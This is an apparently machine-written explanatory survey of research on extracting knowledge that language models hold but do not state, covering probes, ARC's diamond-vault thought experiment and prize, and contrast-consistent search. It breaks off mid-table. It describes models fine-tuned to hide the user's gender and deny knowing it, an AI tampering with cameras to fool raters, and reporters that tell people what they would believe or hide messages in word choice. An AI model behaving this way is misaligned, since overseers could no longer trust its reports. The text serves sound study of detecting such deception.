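# Extracting what a trained model knows but does not say, and what each method assumes about its internals

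## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

Latent knowledge is information that a trained AI model holds and can use but leaves out of its answers or contradicts in them. Most research on extracting it concerns language models, and some uses models deliberately trained to withhold information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a finished language model, which means they trained it a little further on a narrow set of examples. In 500 of the examples, a first-person question on a topic such as health or lifestyle was paired with an answer that suited a woman, though no text stated that the user was one. Other examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. The resulting model tailors its advice to a woman, but when the user asks "Just between us, what's my gender?", it replies that it has no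 information about that.

To check that fine-tuning had taught the model the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues asked two-option questions whose correct answer depended on that gender and could not be guessed from the wording. The original model did about as well as chance. The fine-tuned model scored about as high as the original did when the prompt stated the gender.

The general problem predates this experiment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show, such as those guarding a vault. The model might hold facts that the footage hides, such as that someone has tampered with a camera. The paper puts the word "knows" in quotation marks, and the word still needs that qualification.

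Asking a model what it knows is an unreliable way to find out. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* attributes this to training. A language model first learns to continue human text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation may not be true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) add in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model asked about its beliefs probably does not inspect its internal state, since it only has to produce an answer that fits its training.

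### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network updates each token's numbers separately.

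An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Each layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Information added by an early layer can therefore stay readable many layers later, even if no layer in between uses it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, without seeing the text. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, which measures how far it lies along one direction. Probes need white-box access, which covers the model's activations and weights as well as its inputs and outputs. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. According to Cywiński and colleagues, outside auditors in 2025 generally got only black-box access before a model's release.

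The gender model is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known secret or flaw so they can score detection methods against the right answer. The score is usually AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

### Three working definitions

The loosest definition in use is that a model knows something if the information is decodable from its activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this exact for factual questions. Take a question, a set of correct answers, a set of plausible wrong ones, and any function S that uses the model to score an answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is

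K = (number of correct–wrong pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of all such pairs).

This measure applies the ranking idea behind AUROC to one question at a time. Knowledge is external if the scoring function S may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal if S may also use activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds external knowledge. Across about 1,700 questions on topics such as authors and spouses, a linear probe ranked answers better than any external score in all three models tested, by 40% on average. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions. To guard against the probe supplying the knowledge itself, the definition requires that it never train on the facts it is tested on.

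Under a stricter definition, the model must act on the information. The gender model qualifies, since its advice changes with the gender it has inferred. Christiano used the term "latent knowledge" in much this way in a talk whose abstract Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*. He meant knowledge that a model builds up because it helps with the training task. For example, a video model might work out an object's speed to predict the next frame.

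The remaining definition is based on what the model would report under other conditions. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) counts a model as knowing the answer to a question if it answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal, and as concealing if it knows the answer but gives a different one. Dingeto treats the knowledge as hidden if a prompt, password or trigger can bring the answer back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. He accepts, however, that a little further training can restore some of what "unlearning" methods remove. Someone with the weights and a training budget could therefore reasonably include further training among the conditions that count.

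Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, applied a stricter standard to 13 model organisms built to test lie detectors. Each had to state its hidden belief in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and the belief had to carry over to tasks outside the training. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) instead defines belief by behaviour alone, so a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text consistent with it, when asked directly. By that definition, the gender model does not believe that its user is a woman, so the definition is a poor fit for latent knowledge.

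### Where the definitions disagree

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close the right bracket, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could also read the nesting depth, the number of brackets open at that point, from the residual stream. On harder versions of the task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. When they deleted the directions the probe relied on, the network's accuracy did not drop. Blocking a single attention link, the one from a closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. The network therefore did not need depth in the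 form the probe read, but it may still have used it, because further interventions suggested that the same directions help to steer the attention link.

In a full-sized model the picture is similar but murkier. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 80 layers, play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations. The speakers ranged from high-school student to professor and showed their level only through how they wrote. At layer 8 a probe named the partner's level correctly 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise, a source and a target. They added the difference between the two activations to the target at a chosen layer, and let the model run on. A probe at the last layer measured the effect:

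E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target),

where p is that probe's confidence that the activation belongs to the source. An effect of 0 means that the change died out on the way, and 1 that it arrived in full. At layer 8, where expertise was easiest to read, E was 0.01. It was 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40, where the layer's own probe had fallen to near chance. The high late values deserve less weight than the 0.01, since a change made at the last layer scores about 1 by construction and a change made shortly before it has few layers left to fade in. The evidence also comes from one model reading conversations that it wrote itself. Still, the same split turned up in OLMo-2-1B, a much smaller model: *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe could read the model's running estimate of a hidden state, while replacing the whole residual stream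 at the tested positions did nothing.

What a model acts on can also conflict with what it reports. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, including that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square). The model trained on this false law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that asserted it. Which law the model "really" knows depends on the test. Its solutions are more useful for predicting its errors in physics, and its critique is more useful for catching it in a lie.

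A model may never output knowledge that can be decoded from its activations. For 9% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues asked, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Knowledge that a model clearly uses elsewhere can also be missing from its activations when someone asks for it. The models that Cywiński and colleagues studied can refuse a direct request for their secret without drawing on the secret, so traces of it appear in only a fraction of the runs.

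### What would make it a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements, beyond being readable, for an internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the possibility that no language model meets them.

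Accuracy means that decoded beliefs should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise they could not help explain why the model performs well. A good probe score addresses only this requirement, and even here it can mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier truth probe on the model LLaMA 30b. It correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated statements, such as that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. Scores below 50% suggest that the probe rated a negated sentence much as it rated the plain one, probably because it had learned which words go together. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

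Collecting more labelled sentences does not solve the problem, because the labels have to come from settled, unambiguous facts. For such facts, truth coincides with other properties, like being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

Decoded beliefs are coherent if they respect logic. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to one, and paraphrasing a claim should not change the verdict. This can be tested without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. However, "most Westerners believe this" behaves almost as coherently as "this is true", so coherence does little to show which of the two a method has decoded.

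Uniformity requires that the same way of decoding work across subjects, so that a probe built on statements about cities also works on statements about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because the beliefs worth extracting are about questions no one has labels for. They also concede some weak evidence against it, since Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false differed between positively and negatively phrased statements about the same cities.

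Use requires the model to draw on the state as a belief when it computes its output. If the state is a belief and a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should give worse advice about rainy days. Dingeto ran a similar test on Gemma 2 9B by adding a direction associated with recognising the correct answer to the tokens of a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is good evidence that the direction plays some part in the model's choice, though the answer did not move to the steered option in more than 80% of cases.

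*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from other representations by its standard of correctness, which is truth. Being false makes a belief defective, but not a claim that the model represents as some character's opinion. The two may look alike from the outside, and no probe score can settle which one a model has.

### Methods for any network, and four questions about them

One could try to resolve all this by working out, component by component, how a given network computes its answers, but that work starts over with each new network. Networks that behave alike can differ internally, like the bushes in an image Levinstein and Herrmann borrow from the philosopher Quine, which are trimmed into identical elephants but have different twigs and branches inside. An auditor would much rather have a method that doesn't depend on these internal differences, because it could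 be used on the day a new model is released and on models whose design nobody outside the developer has studied.

Such generality is hard to achieve. Gekhman and colleagues measured a gap between internal and external knowledge of 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama. Dingeto's readout recovered the answer on Gemma 3 with an accuracy of 0.389, and rescaling the activations to limit the effect of a few very large values raised this to 0.735. A method that skips the circuit-level account must rely on assumptions instead, and four questions help identify them.

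- What access does the method need? Some methods only require a conversation with the model. Others need its activations, the right to train on them, or an earlier copy of the model to compare against.
- Where must the knowledge sit? A probe reads a particular layer and token at a particular moment, and finds nothing if the model did not call up the information there.
- What form must it take? Linear probes assume a direction. Other methods assume that the information breaks down into separate features, or that a second model can put it into words.
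- What distinguishes truth from other patterns? Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, note that a probe trained where the model answers correctly may learn the correct answer or merely what the model is about to output, since the two agree on every training example. Methods without labels have their own version of the problem. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, inserted the opinion of a fictional Alice into movie reviews, such methods sorted the reviews by what Alice thought.

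## Training a second network to answer questions: the vault thought experiment

A second network trained to answer questions about a first one may learn to report either what the first network knows or what a human would believe. Christiano and colleagues devised their vault example to study that ambiguity. They proposed ways to train the second network and then looked for imaginable cases in which each would fail, without running any experiments.

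The vault holds a diamond, and an AI system controls the machinery that protects it. The system's central network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos by how safe the diamond looks, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose video gets the highest predicted rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters can judge only what appears on screen. The system may choose actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, because the diamond would look just as safe in the resulting footage.

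Extra sensors would make tampering harder, but a capable enough system might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues want to avoid a contest in which people keep adding sensors to catch their own security system, so they propose questioning the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somewhere account for the tampering.

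### The reporter and the two things it can learn

The reporter is the network that answers the questions. It attaches to the predictor as an extra output, so it can use whatever the predictor has already computed about the scene. Training it requires the predictor's activations and questions with known answers. To get these questions and answers, people let the vault be run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious on screen, and they label only the cases they are sure about. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully about thefts that nobody could spot.

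At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and says that. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" differ only in the last of these cases:

| Case | What the camera shows | What a person would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
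|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief takes it behind a crude picture of the room | Obvious fake | No | No | No |
| After training: a thief takes it and tampers with the camera perfectly | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the video it predicts and a the actions. The translator answers T(z), where T converts the state into human terms. The simulator answers H(v, a), the conclusion a person would draw from v and a. People produced the training labels by watching videos, so every label is a value of H. Whenever people judge correctly, T(z) = H(v, a), and both reporters get exactly the same loss, the error score that training tries to lower.

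If people sometimes judge wrongly, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, since careful labelling might make mistakes rare enough. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train a translator, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Even with perfect labels, the simulator and translator would still score equally well.

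### Bayes nets, and concepts that do not match

To say anything definite about a predictor that nobody has built, Christiano and colleagues assume that it reasons with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities of each variable depend directly only on its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

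Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the opening footage and the actions, infers everything else, and reads off the later footage. A person watching the vault has a Bayes net too, with variables such as the diamond's location. The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A translator could search all the points for the diamond and report whether it lies inside the vault. A simulator would copy only the footage and the actions into the human's net and run the inference there.

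Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method should be able to handle a predictor this simple, and they see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier to train. They recognise that while failure on Bayes nets counts against a method, a method that succeeds on them would still need to be checked against everything else a network might do.

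Better labels are the obvious remedy, but they are not sufficient. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results. The operator might exploit software flaw 9 of a hundred while the observers think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that imitated the observers would score worse. But a reporter that checked for all hundred flaws would score perfectly while still reasoning entirely with human concepts, so it would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

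AI assistants could extend what humans understand, but perhaps not fast enough to keep up with the predictor. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, and this may take far fewer resources than developing science that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might cost much more to train. They want a method that adds only a little to the cost of the original system, since developers under competitive pressure might skip an expensive one.

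Another approach, imitative generalisation, is to search directly for the changes to the human's Bayes net that would let people predict the footage best. The mismatch of concepts becomes a serious obstacle here, because the net that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would make excellent predictions but be unable to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching the human's concepts to the AI's. The textbook example is a human who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that represents the world as atoms, but they worry more about internal structures that no one would recognise as concepts. They were unsure whether this task made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

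### Five ways to favour the translator

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, training has to prefer one for some other reason. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss:

total = (error on the questions) + λ × (penalty),

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Since the translator and the simulator make equal errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The difficulty lies in finding a property of the simulator's calculations that makes it reliably more expensive.

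*Complexity.* A translator can be more complex than a simulator, even though it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The human model has a fixed size, but the predictor can keep growing and its concepts can drift further from ours. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and have names for a few kinds of moving object. A translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each name. As the objects get larger, these patterns grow faster than the rules people use to predict the objects' movements, so for large enough objects, simulating the people takes a shorter program.

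*Computation time.* Penalizing slow answers could favor the translator, because the simulator must run inference through the human's net for even one question, while the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But size again undermines this advantage, since looking up the relevant variables in a predictor with 10¹³ of them could take longer than imitating a person. Some inference is prohibitively hard, such as working out the message behind an encrypted text, but the translator couldn't answer questions that depend on it either. For the penalty to work, the training questions must be hard for a simulator but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues had no way to produce such questions, though they thought this approach more promising than favoring simplicity.

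One proposal is to penalize a reporter during training for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. The predictor computes the video last, and facts about the diamond should be available earlier, so a reporter that depends on the video is suspect. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a false screen that rips an hour later. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a simulator also needs the later computation of whether the rip will reveal the theft. The proposal fails when the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera and then steal the diamond only if the theft is certain to go unnoticed. After the tampering, the theft is still undecided, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter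 that stops at whichever conclusion comes first, "the diamond is safe" or "people will think so", is faster than an honest one and gives the wrong answer.

*Helping to compress the predictor.* This proposal relies on a translator being specific to one predictor. If it tests for a diamond by comparing variables 38 and 187, it produces nonsense on any predictor that stores something else there. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors. Because the translator is so specific, it also carries information about its predictor, and describing the two together might take less space than describing the predictor and a simulator. Training would look for the simplest alternative predictor whose predictions still make the reporter's answers look plausible. The penalty would increase with how much more complex the real predictor is than that alternative.

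A simulator can get around this by working with only one predictor, as the dictionary does. Before answering, it spot-checks whether the predictor matches a stored description, and it outputs nonsense if not. Storing the description takes little space if the predictor is short to describe, and a predictor can be short to describe but still take enormous computation to run, as when a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues did not consider the matter closed, because a good predictor must also describe the people in the room, who are not simple.

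A simulator treats each case separately, so its answers can be inconsistent across many cases. In one example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that all looks well. People do not know that some harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. When this action occurs, the camera shows a diamond about half the time. People see two equally likely explanations for such footage, so a simulator reports tampering in about 25% of all cases with this action and a successful defence in another 25%, with almost no overlap. Unrelated events that common would coincide about 6% of the time. A translator reports tampering in 49% of these cases and a successful defence in 1%, with the small overlap expected of unrelated events. Training could penalise the negative correlation between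 the simulator's two reports.

A reporter might learn to adjust its answers until the correlation disappeared. It would need to know where human expectations are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human's could expose enough of those errors with little computation, without running the huge predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues describe this counterexample as "very far from watertight", and it is the least convincing of the five. A reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible cross-checks without knowing which it would face. Contrast-consistent search later used a far simpler consistency check.

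A researcher studying the network's internals by hand would still have to choose between translator and simulator. If a single neuron tracked the diamond, the researcher could read the answer from that neuron, after ruling out that it tracked what people think about the diamond. If a human concept corresponds to a vast function of the activations, many functions will fit, and the researcher has to choose among them by the same tests of simplicity and consistency that a penalty would apply.

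### Is the worst case the right test?

Christiano and colleagues treat their work as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it fails. The situation has to be coherent but not likely, so a builder whose method worked on every network ever trained would still lose if the breaker could describe a possible network on which it fails. It is reasonable to object that engineering does not normally work this way. Many machine-learning researchers they had spoken to also doubted that theory this far from experiment gets enough feedback to make progress.

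They set the bar high mainly because a method that depends on people being able to catch an AI's mistakes may fail soon after the AI surpasses them, and experiments on weaker systems might not reveal the problem beforehand. They also argue that one can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to implement one. The breaker may use only clear failures, in which the question is plain, the answer is definitely wrong and the model's own predictions depend on the right answer. This restriction lets them postpone defining "knows".

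The timing argument is a good reason to look for a method that always works. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and the counterexamples don't provide much either, since most rely on a predictor vastly larger than the human model. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that training on easy questions would be enough. If they had to act at once, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

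### The prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's research organisation, invited the public to propose training methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that none of the known counterexamples could defeat. A proposal could win even if the organisers could defeat it with a new one. The rules listed nine properties the imagined world could have that would make the problem harder. For example, tampering might leave people with no further action that could ever expose it, and undetectable tampering might have nothing recognisable in common with the crude kind seen in training. The organisers suspected that better data alone would never be enough, and asked for penalties based on the model's internals.

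The first round of the contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but sat on the Center's board. By the end of the contest, the Center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 offered for an especially promising idea or one that took a new insight to break.

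Several entrants suggested that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might take one second to raise a false screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. What happens to the diamond barely changes from one theft to the next, so a translator's answers barely change either. A simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe" at the first theft that leaves no trace on film. But the predictor may not store similar situations in similar ways. If it stores knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes the activations only slightly but reverses the meaning, so a translator's answers would also change abruptly.

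Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that helped another AI with some task, reasoning that true answers would be useful to it. A reporter could exploit this by hiding information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

### From reporters to explanations

Instead of building a reporter, the Center pursued the idea that Christiano and colleagues had probably liked best in 2021, asking why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. Others later trained language models, such as activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. If a diamond is in the room now, it is usually still there a minute later. A translator's answers fit that pattern because something in the predictor makes diamonds stay put, whereas a simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story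 that people would find consistent.

Telling these cases apart requires a precise definition of what it means for a pattern to have a reason. The Center's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* addressed part of that problem, which the Center called central to its approach at the time. On the Alignment Forum, Christiano returned to the Game of Life to show how reasons might help. Two neighbouring sensors may both give irregular readings because one patch of activity covers them or because separate disturbances happen to coincide, and the readings can look the same in either case. In the vault, one would similarly ask whether the usual explanation for footage of a diamond still holds. This could reveal tampering without anyone translating the predictor's concepts, if there is a way to find such explanations inside a large network.

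Finding them has since become the Center's main subject. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports that the Center had moved on from latent knowledge to the "matching sampling principle", roughly the conjecture that one can estimate a network's behaviour by analysing its weights at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The visitor had found the older problem philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers could use such estimates to learn how likely a model is to fail catastrophically before anyone has seen it do so, and then train it to lower that probability. In November 2026, the front page of the Center's blog listed a public contest to improve the estimates for small random networks, and none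 of its summaries mentioned latent knowledge.

Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he still expects explanations to help define training objectives by the causes of what people observe, the kind of objective needed to train a reporter for the vault. But the Center has spent little time on this recently, he says, because finding explanations at all is probably the harder part. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks the next 6 to 12 months may show whether the approach has failed.

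A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives a reason for doubt that applies equally to a reporter. Gradient descent devotes a network's capacity to whatever improves its performance. A search for explanations would have to account for hidden scheming, which may not improve performance, without wasting effort on countless other details that don't improve it either. Christiano's reason for optimism is that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they find. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that this will carry over to neural networks without requiring much more resources than training them.

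## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth by agreement between yes and no

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones without truth labels. It relies instead on the fact that the correct answer to a clear question cannot be both "yes" and "no". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a method that might still work where people cannot check the answers, as in the vault example, but they aimed for it to work on existing models rather than on every conceivable network.

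### From questions to a probe

The method starts from a list of yes/no questions. Researchers complete each question with both answers, so "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Researchers then run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

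The two activations in a pair differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues average the activations a⁺ of all the "yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the activations a⁻ of the "no" texts:

z⁺ = a⁺ − mean(a⁺), z⁻ = a⁻ − mean(a⁻).

The word "Yes" shifts the activations for every "yes" text in roughly the same way, so the subtraction removes that shift. It leaves the difference between true and false texts, because only some of the "yes" texts are true.

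A linear probe then turns each z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·z + b),

where θ is a direction, b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into that range. The number should be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts θ and b to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, for confidence, is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

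Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "yes" text and 0.2 to the "no" text. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both is perfectly consistent, but its confidence term is 0.25. Giving 0 to both reduces the confidence term to 0 but raises the consistency term to 1. The predicted probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

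This training doesn't tie high numbers to truth. A probe that outputs 1 for every true text and 0 for every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Someone has to decide which group is true, and Burns and colleagues took whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. That uses very little information from the labels, but it means CCS could never score below 50%, whereas the methods they compared it with could. They describe a way to make the choice without labels in principle. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts the joint statement in should be the false one.

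### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models released between 2019 and 2021 on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer with the higher probability. To strengthen this baseline, they corrected the model's bias towards one answer by shifting the threshold until half its answers went each way. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

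Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. Compared with zero-shot prompting, CCS raised accuracy on T5 from 58.8% to 71.5% but lowered it on RoBERTa by about two points. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

A four-point gain does little to show whether the probe found knowledge that the outputs lacked. Two other experiments test this more directly. In the first, Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were unaffected, but zero-shot accuracy on a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. That CCS probe read the encoder, the half of the network that processes the input. On activations from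 the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, as one would expect if the damage happened after the encoder. However, a string of *correct* answers had much the same effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers in it.

The second experiment used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in text, and gave it product reviews with no gaps to fill, so its outputs should have contained little information. A classifier built on those outputs was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for CCS.

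Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because truth has a structure that few other features in a network share (a feature is a property represented in the activations, often as a direction). A statement and its negation have opposite truth values but usually the same topic, style and length. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others, so they were finding something more general than a quirk of one task. Those trained on Amazon reviews, for example, averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. However, none of the models was trying to deceive anyone, and Burns and colleagues knew of no existing test in which a model was.

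### Any yes/no property fits the loss

Farquhar and colleagues showed that the logical rule does much less to single out truth than this argument requires. Take any property h that is either 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Now imagine a probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "no" text. Its loss is

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

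confidence: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

The averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. This probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of words, and no probe can have a lower loss. The rule that "yes" and "no" must disagree constrains the two outputs for a single question, but not which questions get a "yes".

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. This theorem requires a small correction to the loss, because the original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Under the original loss, a probe with a constant output does best at 0.4, with a loss of 0.20. Farquhar and colleagues replaced min(p⁺, p⁻) with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻).

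Any trained probe can be altered to match any property g on every question without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from g, the alteration replaces each output p with 1 − p. For example, a pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from one, and the smallest of the four values in the corrected confidence term is still 0.1.

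The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a *linear* probe could compute them or that training would find them. A model may well have no direction for "even number of words". The theorems do show that if CCS finds truth, the loss alone cannot explain why. The reason must lie in how the model arranges its activations and which directions training favours.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

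To find out what training favours in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting points (seeds). Alongside CCS, they ran two standard methods on the difference between the two activations in each pair: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which divides data into compact groups.

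In the first experiment, a random half of the film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Both texts in a pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, all three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy was 50% with them. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

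It may seem odd that CCS could pick up a word that is the same in both texts of a pair, since a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts the same number and fail on consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. A model may represent a combination of two features as a further feature with its own direction. Suppose one direction has the value 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 otherwise:

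| End of the text | Value along the direction | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | +0.5 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | −0.5 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | −0.5 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | +0.5 |

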